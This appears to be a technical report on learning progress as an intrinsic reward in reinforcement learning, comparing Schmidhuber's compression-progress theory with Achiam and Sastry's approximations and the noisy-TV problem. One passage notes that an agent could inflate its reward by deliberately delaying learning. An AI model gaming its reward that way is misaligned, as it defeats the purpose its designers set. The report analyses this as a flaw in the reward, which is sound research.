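# Learning progress as an intrinsic reward, and whether it tracks what can be learned about a target distribution

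## The reward and the problem it is meant to solve

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it as much reward as possible. The reward normally comes from outside the agent, such as a game's score or a signal that a robot has reached the right place. An *intrinsic reward* is one the agent computes for itself, separately from any reward for the external task. Learning progress is an intrinsic reward that measures how much the agent has improved at predicting its observations. An agent that maximises it should, if all goes well, seek out experience from which it still has something to learn. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the idea in 1991, and researchers are still publishing new variants of it.

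Intrinsic rewards are useful in practice because external rewards are often rare. An agent that gets a single point for finding the exit of a maze has no guidance until it stumbles on the exit, which may never happen. An intrinsic reward can guide it in the meantime. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2022) describes the main approach as a weighted sum of the two rewards, $r = \alpha r_{int} + \beta r_{ext}$, where either weight can be zero. With $\beta = 0$, the agent explores only to improve its predictions.

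### An agent in two parts

The agent has a *predictive model* and a *policy*. The predictive model, also called a dynamics model or world model, takes the current state and an action and gives probabilities for what will happen next. The policy chooses the actions. Each action produces a *transition*, which consists of a state, the action taken in it, and the state that follows. A learning algorithm adjusts the model to predict such transitions better, and the policy's reward is the size of the improvement. Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, counts a separate reward optimiser among the crucial ingredients of the scheme. The model is trained only to predict, so the policy has to learn which actions will lead to better predictions.

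Most machine learning uses a dataset assembled before training starts. Here the policy's choices determine the data the model trains on, called the *training stream*. If an agent never leaves the first room of a building, its model trains only on transitions from that room, and a low loss on those is no evidence about its loss in the second room.

The model also has to change as observations arrive, or there is no improvement to reward. In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), including Schmidhuber, use this point to argue against calling current language-model agents "curious". These agents' weights usually stay fixed while they work. More context or a different sampling method changes their output but doesn't update a model of the environment. Amayuelas and colleagues would reserve "curiosity" for systems that improve their predictions through interaction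 and choose what to do next based on the improvement they expect, though they leave open whether some computation inside the context window might amount to the same thing.

### What the loss is made of

Training lowers the *loss*, which measures how badly the model predicts. For a model that outputs probabilities, the standard loss is *surprisal*, $-\log p$, where $p is the probability the model gave to what happened. Since $\log p$ is the log-likelihood, lowering this loss is the same as raising the log-likelihood. With base-2 logarithms, surprisal is measured in bits. An outcome has a surprisal of 1 bit if the model gave it probability 1/2, 3 bits if the model gave it 1/8, and 0 bits if the model was certain of it.

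Take a fair coin and a model that gives heads a probability of 0.9. Heads costs this model 0.15 bits and tails costs it 3.32, so its average loss is about 1.74 bits per toss. A model with the correct probabilities would average 1 bit, and no model can do better, because the coin really is random. That 1 bit is the coin's *entropy*. The remaining 0.74 bits are the price of having the wrong probabilities, and the name for this excess is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, between the true distribution and the model's. In general

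$$\text{expected loss} = H(P) + \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, p_\theta),$$

where $P$ is the true distribution, $H(P)$ its entropy, and $p_\theta$ the distribution that the model gives with parameters $\theta$. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. For a learner capable of finding the right probabilities, then, the entropy is the *noise floor*, which no training can remove, and the divergence is the *reducible error*. The agent sees only the sum. Almost everything difficult about curiosity rewards comes from that.

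### Rewarding error, and the noisy TV

Schmidhuber's first curious agents, in 1990, received intrinsic reward in proportion to their model's prediction error. The reward was meant to send the agent where its model predicts badly, because there is presumably something to learn there. As the model improves, the reward fades and the agent moves on.

Surprisal alone can be a surprisingly effective reward. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 environments with no other reward. In 75% of the Atari games, the better of their two main variants collected more points than an agent acting at random, although no agent received the score during training. Burda and colleagues suspect this is partly because game designers make games that keep showing new things to players who do well.

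Randomness breaks the reasoning. Even a perfect model goes on paying the agent, on average, the entropy of each transition, so the agent has cause to seek out the transitions with the most entropy. The standard illustration is the *noisy TV*, a screen of endless unpredictable images that holds an error-seeking agent in front of it. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, put the trouble into one formula. For an ideal Bayesian predictor,

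$$\mathbb{E}[\text{surprisal}] = \text{information gain} + \text{entropy of the noise}.$$

*Information gain* is the divergence between the learner's beliefs about the environment before and after the observation. It shrinks as the learner works out how the environment behaves, but the entropy term does not, so late in training a surprisal reward consists almost entirely of entropy.

Burda and colleagues saw no sign of this in their games, so they tested for it in a maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and earned a point only on reaching it. With this external reward alone, the agent never found the goal. With surprisal added, it typically learned to reach the goal every time. They then put a TV in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, though some agents eventually reached the goal consistently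 when the run was long enough. But these agents also had an external reward drawing them away from the TV, which an agent exploring on intrinsic reward alone would lack.

The remote control made the test harder. One of the two variants Burda and colleagues tried computes its error on features trained to capture what the agent can influence. This should filter out a TV that is simply on in the background, but it offers much less protection when the agent's own action triggers the noise. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, count both cases as forms of the noisy-TV problem and describe robust exploration in its presence as still an open question. Burda and colleagues also point out that the same persistent error can arise without true randomness, from a weak learning algorithm, a model too simple for the task or a partly hidden state.

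### Rewarding the fall in error

The remedy Schmidhuber proposed in 1991 was to reward improvement in place of error. In its simplest form the agent computes the loss on a sample, updates the model, computes the loss again and takes the difference:

$$r = L(\theta) - L(\theta'),$$

with $\theta$ the parameters before the update and $\theta'$ those after it. Graves and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks*, call this quantity *prediction gain*. The broader term *learning progress* covers any measure of how much the model has improved over some interval.

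Schmidhuber illustrates the intended behaviour with an environment of red and blue boxes. Each red box contains a new geometric pattern that the model can easily learn, and each blue box contains a white noise generator. An agent rewarded for error would stay at a blue box, where the error never falls. An agent rewarded for progress is rewarded when it opens a new red box, but only until the model has learned the pattern, and it gets no lasting reward from the blue boxes. It therefore has to find only a short policy, which is to open the next unopened red box. Schmidhuber compares this agent to an infant who is bored both by what it already understands and by what it cannot understand at all.

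Noise can still yield a small reward. In the coin example, the model's loss falls from 1.74 bits to 1 as its probability for heads moves from 0.9 to 0.5, so the coin yields 0.74 bits of progress and then no more. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, prove more generally that the total improvement available from a purely random source is finite and equals the starting loss minus the entropy. Their proof assumes that loss is the expected loss on a fixed distribution and that every rise in loss is subtracted from the agent's reward. In practice, an agent usually measures loss on a few samples that its own policy selected, and the guarantee does not apply in that case.

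*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) treats each reward as the current error minus an estimate of the noise floor. The error reward sets the floor to zero, which is right only in a deterministic world. The one-step progress reward uses the model's error on the same transition just after the update, a rough estimate that is only as good as the model at that point.

### How much can still be learned, and how fast

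Whether a box is learnable depends as much on the learner as on the box. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give the example of a strong pseudorandom generator, a short deterministic program whose output no observer with realistic computing power can tell from true noise without the secret key. Schmidhuber's similar example is the digits of π, which a very short program can generate but which a simple statistical learner will never predict better than chance. The same box can therefore be learnable for one agent and unlearnable for another. In practice, the relevant floor is the lowest loss that the particular model and training method can reach, which can be well above the entropy.

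*Learnability* is how far and how fast a given learner's expected loss on a distribution can still fall. "How far" is the difference between the learner's current loss and the lowest loss it can reach. "How fast" is how much the learner can expect its loss to fall during its next stretch of training. A source can score high on one and low on the other.

Suppose an agent can tune a radio to one of three stations, which play a jingle, speech in an unfamiliar language, and static. The numbers below are invented and are in bits per sound. Each visit to the jingle station removes half of the remaining learnable error there, and each visit to the speech station removes 2%.

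| Station | Loss now | Floor | Still to learn | Drop from the next visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jingle | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| Speech | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.04 |
| Static | 8.0 | 8.0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent rewarded for error listens to static. Of the other two stations, the speech has ten times as much left to learn, but the jingle offers two and a half times the immediate gain. Prediction gain measures the speed of learning, so an agent that always takes the largest next drop in error starts with the jingle. This mistake does little harm with these curves, because the jingle's next drop falls to 0.025 after two visits. The agent then switches to the speech and stays there for 24 visits before returning to the jingle.

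Now suppose the loss on speech stays flat for the first fifty visits, because the model has to learn to separate the words before it can predict any of them. The jingle's gains keep halving but never quite reach zero, so the agent never leaves. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) raises this objection to progress signals based on changes in loss, which register no progress across such a plateau even if the model is still learning. A far-sighted policy could in principle accept fifty visits without reward to gain 2 bits later, and Schmidhuber leaves this kind of trade-off to the reinforcement learner. But the policy would need some way to predict the drop in loss, and past gains on that station don't provide one.

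Other measures have the opposite bias. Finzi and colleagues define *epiplexity* as the structural information that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data, and suggest estimating it roughly as the area between the loss curve and its final value. For the original radio, that area is 0.4 for the jingle and 100 for the speech. The speech scores so much higher partly because there is more to learn and partly because learning it takes longer.

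### What the reward is supposed to achieve

Researchers value a fall in loss as a means to some other objective. They have used learning progress to pursue three different objectives, and they do not always say which one they mean.

One possible goal is a model that matches the environment's true dynamics, with error measured by the KL divergence between the two. In *Surprise-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Achiam and Sastry (2017) start from this divergence and derive learning progress as an approximation to it. They average the divergence over the states and actions that the policy visits, so the agent's own choices still affect which states and actions count.

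Another objective is accuracy on a *target distribution*, the fixed distribution of situations on which the model must ultimately predict well. Kim, Sano and colleagues (2020), in *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity*, write the target as $\mu$ and the expected loss on it as $L_\mu$. The natural reward is $L_\mu(\theta) - L_\mu(\theta')$, the prediction gain on the target itself. An exploring agent can seldom compute this reward, because evaluating the model on a broad target after every step takes too much computation, and in an unknown environment the agent does not know what the target is. Kim and colleagues therefore describe progress on the agent's own history as a stand-in. They expect it to suit a wide range of targets but acknowledge that it is not guaranteed to suit all of them.

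The last objective is the return on an external task, such as reaching the exit or winning the game. Elmoznino and colleagues hope that a good model can support whatever tasks come later, through planning or through the representations it has acquired. Burda and colleagues studied surprisal rather than progress, but their results show how much this depends on the task. In some of their Atari games the curious agent did worse than a random one, partly, they say, because the score was only weakly linked to the agent's exploration.

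These objectives can diverge even in the example of the red and blue boxes. Suppose the supply of red boxes is endless, so the agent opens one after another and makes progress on each. If the target distribution consists of patterns like those in the red boxes, the agent is doing what its designers wanted. If the target is a set of green boxes in the next room, the agent may never see one, and training on red patterns may even worsen its predictions about green ones. And if the key to the exit is at the bottom of a blue box, an agent that has learned to avoid blue boxes will leave it there. The agent collects the same reward in all three cases. The rest of this report examines whether, and under what conditions, a policy that maximises progress on its own training stream serves any of the three objectives.

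## Schmidhuber's definition of progress over the whole history

The formula for prediction gain, $L(\theta) - L(\theta')$, doesn't specify which data the loss covers. Schmidhuber computes it over everything the agent has observed so far. The first agents rewarded for progress, in 1991, used measures that took less computation. Fifteen years later, *Developmental Robotics, Optimal Artificial Curiosity, Creativity, Music, and the Fine Arts* (Schmidhuber, 2006) set out a full framework for measuring progress over the whole history, and the 2010 theory builds on it. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026), a proposal for curious agents, rewards improvement in predictive compression, as Schmidhuber does, and combines this reward with costs.

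### From four ingredients to a reward

The four ingredients of Schmidhuber's theory are a model that predicts or compresses the agent's history, an algorithm that trains the model, an intrinsic reward for each improvement in the model, and a separate reinforcement learner that chooses the agent's actions.

The agent lives once, for $T$ steps, and nobody resets the world for another try. At each step $t$ it receives an input $x(t)$ and a reward $r(t)$ and carries out an action $y(t)$. The record of all of these up to time $t$ is the history, $h(\le t)$. Let $C(p, h)$ be the cost of a model $p$ on a history $h$, so that a better model has a lower cost. The intrinsic reward is then

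$$r_{int}(t+1) = C\big(p(t),\, h(\le t+1)\big) - C\big(p(t+1),\, h(\le t+1)\big).$$

The old model $p(t)$ has learned from the history up to time $t$. The agent acts and observes the result, and the learning algorithm produces a new model $p(t+1)$, which has also learned from the latest observation. The agent then scores both models on the same history, including that observation, and the reward is how much better the new model scores.

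The old and new models need to be scored on the same history. If the old model were scored on the old history and the new model on the longer one, the extra observation would usually add to the new model's loss, and the agent would seem to get worse just because its history had grown.

Learning and scoring can take much longer than one step, so the theory also has an asynchronous version. The learning algorithm copies the history, works on the copy in the background, and gives the reward after comparing the two models on that copy. By the time the reward arrives, the agent may have done many other things, and the reinforcement learner has to work out which actions led to it.

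### Three measures of a model's quality

The simplest cost is the summed prediction error. The model predicts each event from what came before it, and the squared errors add up over the entire history:

$$C_{xry}(p, h(\le t)) = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \big(e_x(\tau)^2 + e_r(\tau)^2 + e_y(\tau)^2\big),$$

where $e_x$, $e_r$ and $e_y$ are the errors on the inputs, the rewards and the agent's own actions. For a model that outputs probabilities, the natural equivalent is the sum of its surprisals. Either way, there is an easy way to cheat. A model that simply stores the history makes no errors on it, although it has found no regularity and can't predict anything new.

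*Description length* closes this loophole by counting the bits in the model as well. The description length $C_l$ is the number of bits needed to write down the model, plus the number needed to correct its errors so that the history can be reconstructed exactly. For a probabilistic model, the second part is the summed surprisal, because encoding an event takes about as many bits as its surprisal. Schmidhuber's example is a model that represents the world as a 3D simulation. Adding a polygon makes the simulation longer to describe, so it lowers $C_l$ only if it saves more bits in the corrections than it adds to the model.

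Schmidhuber calls a fall in this total *compression progress*. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) point out in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* that ordinary learning progress leaves out the size of the model, and that information gain usually does too. The lowest possible description length is essentially the history's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs it. No general method can compute this number, but the reward depends only on the totals for two models that the agent actually has.

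A very short description is of little use if it takes a year to produce a prediction. The last measure therefore adds the logarithm of the running time $\tau$:

$$C_{l\tau}(p, h(\le t)) = C_l(p, h(\le t)) + \log \tau(p, h(\le t)).$$

With base-2 logarithms, saving one bit counts as much as halving the running time. A model that is 5 bits shorter but 64 times slower is one bit worse overall, since $\log_2 64 = 6$. Under this measure, an agent can also earn a reward for finding a faster model of the same length.

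### A pattern in a lamp

Suppose an agent watches a lamp that flashes red or green once a second. At first its model treats every flash as a coin toss. This model takes 10 bits to write down, plus 1 bit per flash for corrections. The lamp actually repeats the same sequence of eight flashes. A model that says "repeat these eight flashes" takes 22 bits for the instructions and 8 for the sequence, and needs no corrections.

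| Flashes seen | Coin model | Pattern model | Saved by switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 18 bits | 30 bits | −12 |
| 20 | 30 bits | 30 bits | 0 |
| 40 | 50 bits | 30 bits | 20 |
| 100 | 110 bits | 30 bits | 80 |

After eight flashes, describing the pattern saves no bits because it has not yet repeated. Suppose the learning algorithm finds the pattern at the fortieth flash. The old model needs 50 bits to encode the history and the new one needs 30, so the agent receives a reward of 20. At the forty-first flash, the old and new models are both the pattern model, so both need 30 bits. The reward is now zero, which is what boredom means in the theory, and it stays zero as long as the lamp keeps to its pattern.

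A lamp that flashes at random gives no reward from the start. Listing forty random flashes takes 40 bits plus the instructions for reading the list, which is no better than the coin model. If progress were measured by summed surprisal alone, the list would remove all 40 bits of error, and the agent would get a large reward for memorising noise. A lamp that never lights up soon gives no reward either.

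### Why easy patterns come first

As with the red and blue boxes, the reward depends on the learner. A learner that could only recognise repeats of up to sixteen flashes would gain nothing from a lamp whose sequence was a thousand flashes long. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, applies the same reasoning to music. A song just heard ten times in a row is too predictable, and one with a completely unfamiliar rhythm and tonality seems arbitrary. Listeners who have studied twelve-tone music tend to enjoy Schönberg more than others do, because they can find the order in his music.

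In that account, the *beauty* of some data to an observer grows as the observer needs fewer bits to encode it. Its *interestingness* is the rate at which beauty increases, or the steepness of the learning curve. The agent therefore loses interest in things that would take more effort than others to learn, as well as in the familiar and the apparently random. A pattern that the learner can find soon brings reward soon, and the reinforcement learner can quickly discover which actions lead to it.

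The size of the reward is another matter. Adding up the rewards over a whole life with description length as the cost, most of the terms cancel, which leaves

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_{int}(t+1) = \ell(p(0)) + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} s(t+1) - C_l\big(p(T), h(\le T)\big),$$

where $\ell(p(0))$ is the length of the first model and $s(t+1)$ is the surprisal of each observation under the model the agent had just before it arrived. For the lamp this gives 10 + 40 − 30 = 20 bits, as before. Without the charge for model length, the total is the area between the losses the agent actually suffered and those its final model would have had on the same observations. That is close to how Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity.

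So the agent earns its reward on data that it failed to predict at the time and can explain afterwards. If it had found the lamp's pattern at the twenty-fifth flash, it would have earned 5 bits, and at the hundredth it would have earned 80. In a sense this is intended, since Schmidhuber reserves the word *discovery* for unusually large breakthroughs, such as the law of gravity, which compressed all earlier observations of falling apples at once. But it also means that a slow learner can earn more than a quick one from the same lamp. In the 2010 theory some actions may trigger the learning algorithm, and an agent that can take them could increase its reward by putting off learning while unexplained data accumulates. Discounting later rewards would penalize the delay, but Schmidhuber advises against discounting because he thinks it distorts the real rewards.

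### Leaving the long term to the reinforcement learner

The definition rewards one improvement at a time, so the reinforcement learner has to choose between stations in the radio example. Its objective is to maximize the expected sum of all intrinsic rewards until the end of the agent's life. Schmidhuber separates the reward from the learning method. The reward defines progress, and any reinforcement learning method can try to maximize it. A short-sighted method produces a short-sighted agent, but a better method can replace it without any change to the reward.

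This makes the reinforcement learner's task hard, because each reward disappears as the model learns whatever produced it, and the learner has to predict that decline. Schmidhuber acknowledges that traditional methods are not guaranteed to do this well. He cites as an ideal AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematically optimal reinforcement learner, which no computer can run. He also describes the *Gödel machine*, a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will increase its expected reward. Neither gives a robot with a limited processor a way to decide whether to keep listening to speech that it has failed to understand fifty times.

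Herrmann and Schmidhuber return to this gap in 2026. They argue that progress measures are mostly retrospective, because the agent learns how useful an observation was only after working to learn from it. They ask whether past progress can predict future progress, and prove that the chance of another breakthrough falls exponentially with the time since the last one. Experiments on three very simple kinds of universal computer support the result. So, on average, it is sensible to leave a source that has stopped yielding progress. But their theory concerns further computation on fixed data, averaged over the data that computer programs might produce, so it does not rule out a plateau like the one at the speech station.

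### What the early systems measured

The full definition requires a lot of computation, because scoring a model on a history of $t$ steps takes about $t$ predictions and the reward needs two such scores at every step. Over a million steps, this adds up to about a trillion predictions. Storage is less of a problem. Schmidhuber estimates that half the capacity of a human brain could hold a lifetime of sensory input at about 100,000 bits per second. In 2006, he wrote that he knew of no experiment that had used a measure that re-evaluates the model on the whole history. The early experiments therefore tested approximations to the theory, with limited predictors and a constant amount of computation per step.

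*Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) gave the agent a second network, the *confidence network*, which learned how reliable the world model's predictions were in each situation. In one version, it predicted the size of the model's error. Both networks learned a little after every observation, and the agent's reward was the fall in the predicted error. At a source of noise, the actual error varies from one observation to the next. A slowly trained confidence network averages over this variation, so its prediction stabilizes and the reward approaches zero. Bhaskara and Wang later interpreted rewards from this period as special cases of subtracting an estimated noise floor.

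The paper also proposes a variant in which another network predicts the change that learning will cause in the model's *output*, and the reward is the absolute size of that expected change. Random fluctuations again tend to cancel out. But this variant rewards steady change in any direction, so a model whose predictions steadily got worse would also earn a reward.

Schmidhuber tested the approach in a world of 100 states that responded to the agent partly at random and partly in fixed ways. The world model's error on the fixed responses fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration, because the agent soon concentrated on the states where its model could still improve. The tenfold figure is a best case, and random exploration is a weak baseline. The experimenter also knew which responses were predictable and tested the model on exactly those, but the agent never had this information.

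Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1995), in *Reinforcement Driven Information Acquisition in Non-Deterministic Environments*, replaced the networks with a table of counts. For each state and action, the agent recorded how often each next state had followed and used the frequencies as its estimated probabilities. Its reward was the change in the estimates for the action it had just tried. They measured this change as the sum of the absolute differences, as the change in entropy, and as the KL divergence between the new and old estimates.

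For a table like this, the last of these is close to the ideal. After $c$ tries of an action, the new estimates match the recorded frequencies exactly, so the summed surprisal over the record falls by $c$ times the divergence. The 1995 reward is therefore the whole-history progress per recorded try, except that it leaves out outcomes seen for the first time. Updating one row of the table doesn't change the others, so the agent only needs to look at the row it just updated.

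The larger of their two test worlds had 100 states and 100 actions. In 99 of the states every action had a fixed result, and in the last one every action sent the agent to a random state. The agent had to learn this randomness by estimating 10,000 equal probabilities. When rewarded for changes in entropy, it learned to return to that state as quickly as possible. It took 26 million steps to bring the total entropy of its estimates to 459.0, compared with a true value of 460.5. Random exploration took 1.6 billion steps, about sixty times as many. However, almost everything worth learning was in one state, and Storck and colleagues called for comparisons with better competitors.

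The system that Schmidhuber developed between 1997 and 2002 used bets between two modules instead of a score on past data. The modules, called the left brain and the right brain, wrote programs that served as experiments and bet intrinsic reward on the results. When they predicted different outcomes, they ran the program, and the module that was wrong gave the reward it had bet to the one that was right. Once both could predict the outcome, they had nothing left to bet on. Running programs took time and so lowered the reward per unit of time, which gave the modules an incentive to choose quick, informative experiments. This was the only one of the early systems to account for the time that learning takes, though it was not guaranteed to do so optimally.

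Leaving out the older history can do worse than make the reward noisy. Suppose an agent's model has room for only one eight-flash pattern, and the agent moves back and forth between two lamps with different patterns. Each time it returns to a lamp, it has to relearn the pattern, and a reward based on recent flashes rewards it again. This can go on forever without the agent ever knowing both patterns. If progress is measured over the whole history, and that history holds equal amounts of data from each lamp, the bits saved on one lamp are lost on the other, so the cycle yields no reward. Schmidhuber acknowledges that a measure based only on recent data can overlook a decline on earlier data. The table of counts did not have this problem, but a neural network can, because all its predictions share the same weights.

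### A history of the agent's own making

Even the ideal measure evaluates the model only on the agent's own training stream, so how much a situation counts depends on how often the agent has been in it. Suppose the record contains 10,000 flashes of a lamp and ten glimpses of a corridor. Saving a hundredth of a bit per flash counts as 100 bits of progress, while learning the corridor well enough to save 5 bits per glimpse counts as only 50, even if the agent will spend all its remaining time in corridors. Schmidhuber's definition has no target distribution to correct this weighting.

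*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) distinguishes describing stored data from acquiring evidence. In its formal example, one of two buttons reveals which world the agent is in, and the informative button is designated only after the method for scoring the history is fixed. An agent that has pressed only the uninformative button can describe its history as briefly as possible and still not know which world it is in.

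To connect the history to anything beyond it, Schmidhuber openly assumes that in realistic worlds a better explanation of the past can only help in predicting the future and solving external tasks. Patterns in nature do tend to repeat. Gravity, for example, works the same way on Jupiter as on Mars. But the assumption is about the environment, and the reward does not measure whether it holds. Storck and colleagues report that exploration helped the agent collect external reward sooner in one of their test environments, but that curiosity slowed it down in another.

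## Achiam and Sastry's derivation and its approximations

Scoring a model on its whole history is too slow for an agent that collects thousands of transitions between updates. Achiam and Sastry wanted a reward that needs only a prediction or two per transition, so that they could use it with neural networks on robot control tasks and Atari games. They started from an ideal reward that no agent can compute and derived two approximations. One is surprisal, and the other is a form of learning progress that compares the current model with an older copy on the transitions the agent has just collected. Each approximation omits a different term, and much of its behavior follows from that omission.

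### The intended objective

The model and the policy train side by side. The model's parameters $\theta$ change to lower its average surprisal on stored transitions, while the policy $\pi$ changes to raise

$$J(\pi) + \eta\, \mathbb{E}_{s,a \sim \pi}\big[\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, p_\theta)[s,a]\big].$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the total external reward that the policy collects in an episode. The average is over the states $s$ that the policy visits and the actions $a$ that it takes. The weight $\eta$ sets how much exploration counts.

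The divergence is the reducible error, so the objective rewards visiting places where the model still has a lot to learn. Achiam and Sastry expect those places to be unfamiliar, because the model has trained only on transitions the agent has already seen. In the radio example, this ideal reward would be 2.0 bits for the speech, 0.2 for the jingle and zero for the static. It depends on how far the loss can still fall, not on how fast. One of the approximations later introduces the preference for quick gains.

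The exploration term falls to zero for every policy once the model is right, so it does not measure success. Achiam and Sastry want it to fade, because an agent that has explored enough should go on to learn from the external reward.

An ordinary reinforcement learner could pursue this objective if each transition gave an intrinsic reward of $\log P(s'|s,a) - \log p_\theta(s'|s,a)$, which averages out to the divergence. But the agent cannot compute this reward because it does not know $P$, which its model is still learning to approximate.

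### Surprisal leaves out the entropy

The divergence equals the expected surprisal minus the entropy. Dropping the entropy leaves the reward $-\log p_\theta(s'|s,a)$, which the agent can compute from one prediction. Achiam and Sastry consider this approximation reasonable while the entropy is small and the model is still far from the truth.

Entropy affects the policy mainly when it differs from place to place. If every transition has 3 bits of entropy, every policy earns the same extra reward in an episode of fixed length, so the agent's choices don't change. If only the transitions in one corner of the world have 3 bits of entropy, that corner acts as a noisy TV, attracting the agent with randomness it can't learn to predict.

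In a deterministic world, surprisal is hardly an approximation of the divergence. If the agent rounds every measurement to a fixed number of decimals, the entropy of each outcome is zero and the surprisal equals the divergence. When states are continuous quantities such as positions and speeds, the entropy is minus infinity and the divergence is infinite. For this case, Achiam and Sastry argue in a footnote that the entropy term can be dropped because it is the same everywhere.

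Their models predict each measurement with a Gaussian distribution, which has a mean $\mu_i$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$. The surprisal is then

$$\sum_i \left( \frac{(s'_i - \mu_i)^2}{2\sigma_i^2} + \log \sigma_i \right) + \text{constant}.$$

An error of a given size costs more when the model was confident. One might hope that a model able to learn the size of the noise would also lose interest in it, but it does not. As the model learns the right $\sigma_i$, the squared term settles at an average of 1/2, while $\log \sigma_i$ stays. Each doubling of the noise adds $\log 2$ to the reward, about 0.69 nats, on every visit. (A nat is the unit for natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits.)

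Achiam and Sastry suggest that this attraction to noise may not matter if the agent finds the external reward before its model is close to perfect. This argument is somewhat persuasive for a game with a score, but it doesn't apply to an agent that explores only to improve its model.

### Learning progress leaves out the remaining error

The other approximation brings in a second set of parameters, $\theta'$. Adding and subtracting its log-probability inside the average gives

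$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, p_\theta) = \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, p_{\theta'}) + \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P}\left[\log \frac{p_{\theta'}(s'|s,a)}{p_\theta(s'|s,a)}\right].$$

A divergence is never negative, so the last term is a lower bound on the left-hand side. The agent can estimate this term from two predictions and one observed outcome. The entropy cancels because both models predict outcomes with the same randomness.

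The bound holds for any $\theta'$, but a bad choice of $\theta'$ makes it useless and can even make it negative. The bound is tightest when $p_{\theta'}$ is closest to the true distribution. Achiam and Sastry therefore let $\theta$ be the parameters before some training and $\theta'$ the parameters $k$ updates later. The reward is then the prediction gain over $k$ updates, which they call *k-step learning progress*.

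Achiam and Sastry drop the term for the model's remaining error. The invented numbers below show the effect of dropping it on three transitions, in bits averaged over outcomes.

| Transition | Entropy | Divergence before | Divergence after | Intended reward | Surprisal | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow to learn | 0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Quick to learn | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
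| Noise, fully learned | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 0 |

Surprisal ranks the slow transition above the quick one, as intended, but ranks noise above both. Progress gives no reward for the noise, but it gives four times as much reward for the quick transition as for the slow one, even though far more remains to be learned about the slow one. The bound recovers 80% of the intended reward on the quick transition and 5% on the slow one.

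If the agent kept returning to the slow transition until the model had learned it, the rewards would add up to 2.0 bits, compared with 0.5 for the quick one. Schmidhuber's reinforcement learner could in principle take this into account because it maximises reward over a whole life. Achiam and Sastry's cannot, because each policy update uses only the rewards within an episode, which lasts at most 500 steps in the control tasks, and the same pair of models scores the entire episode. The improvement that follows from those steps comes in later iterations, so it is not included in the sum that the policy maximises.

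The policy that maximises a lower bound scores at least as well on the true objective as on the bound, but another policy may do much better on the objective and worse on the bound. In the table, an agent that always makes the quick transition scores 0.4 on the bound and 0.5 on the objective, while one that always makes the slow transition scores 0.1 and 2.0. Maximising the bound therefore selects the quick transition, which scores a quarter as much on the objective as the slow one.

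Variational inference, a standard way to approximate Bayesian beliefs, also maximises a lower bound. The method is sound there because the bounded quantity, the log-probability of the data under a fixed model, doesn't depend on the approximation, so every rise in the bound narrows the gap. In Achiam and Sastry's case, the policy affects both the objective and the gap, and it can close the gap simply by keeping the agent where the current model is already accurate.

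### A bound on an older model

There is also a problem of timing. When the agent collects transitions at iteration $t$, the model of $k$ updates later does not exist yet. Achiam and Sastry therefore use the current model as the better one and an old copy as the worse one:

$$r_t = \log p_{\theta_t}(s'|s,a) - \log p_{\theta_{t-k}}(s'|s,a).$$

The inequality still holds, but it now bounds the divergence of the model from $k$ updates ago. The reward omits the current model's divergence, which is what the agent should seek out at iteration $t$ under the objective. Just after the updates on the two learnable transitions in the table, the current model has 1.9 bits left to learn about the slow one and 0.1 about the quick one. The agent's reward is 0.1 for the slow one and 0.4 for the quick one.

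The shift also changes the role of $k$. In the derivation, a larger $k$ gives the later model more time to approach the truth, so the bound should tighten. In the reward the agent receives, however, the gap is the current model's divergence from the truth, whatever the value of $k$. A larger $k$ only means that the current model is compared with an older one. With $k = 10$, a pattern learned in a single update keeps producing reward for ten iterations.

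Kim and colleagues call this reward *δ-progress* and state two assumptions behind using it as a substitute for progress on a target distribution. The first is that training on a transition lowers the loss on the target only through the loss on that same transition. This ignores generalisation, which is the main reason for training a neural network. The second is that the next gain on a transition will be about as large as the last one. They found the interval difficult to tune, and warn that a long one makes the agent too optimistic about future gains, while a short one can make it give up early on hard transitions. Storing the old copies also takes memory, and with their networks any interval above three updates was impractical. Achiam and Sastry could use an interval of ten because their models had at most two hidden layers of 64 units.

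### Which data earns the reward

Achiam and Sastry's algorithm repeats six steps:

1. The agent follows its current policy and collects a batch of transitions.
2. It adds them to a *replay memory*, a store of past transitions.
3. It computes an intrinsic reward for each new transition, using the current model and, for learning progress, the old copy.
4. It rescales these rewards.
5. It updates the policy.
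6. It updates the model on a sample from the replay memory.

The model trains last, so neither the current model nor the old one has seen the new transitions when the agent scores them. This avoids the bias of testing a model on data it has just trained on, which the next section discusses. But it also means the agent is rewarded for new transitions that show where the model improved, even though data the agent collected earlier caused the improvement.

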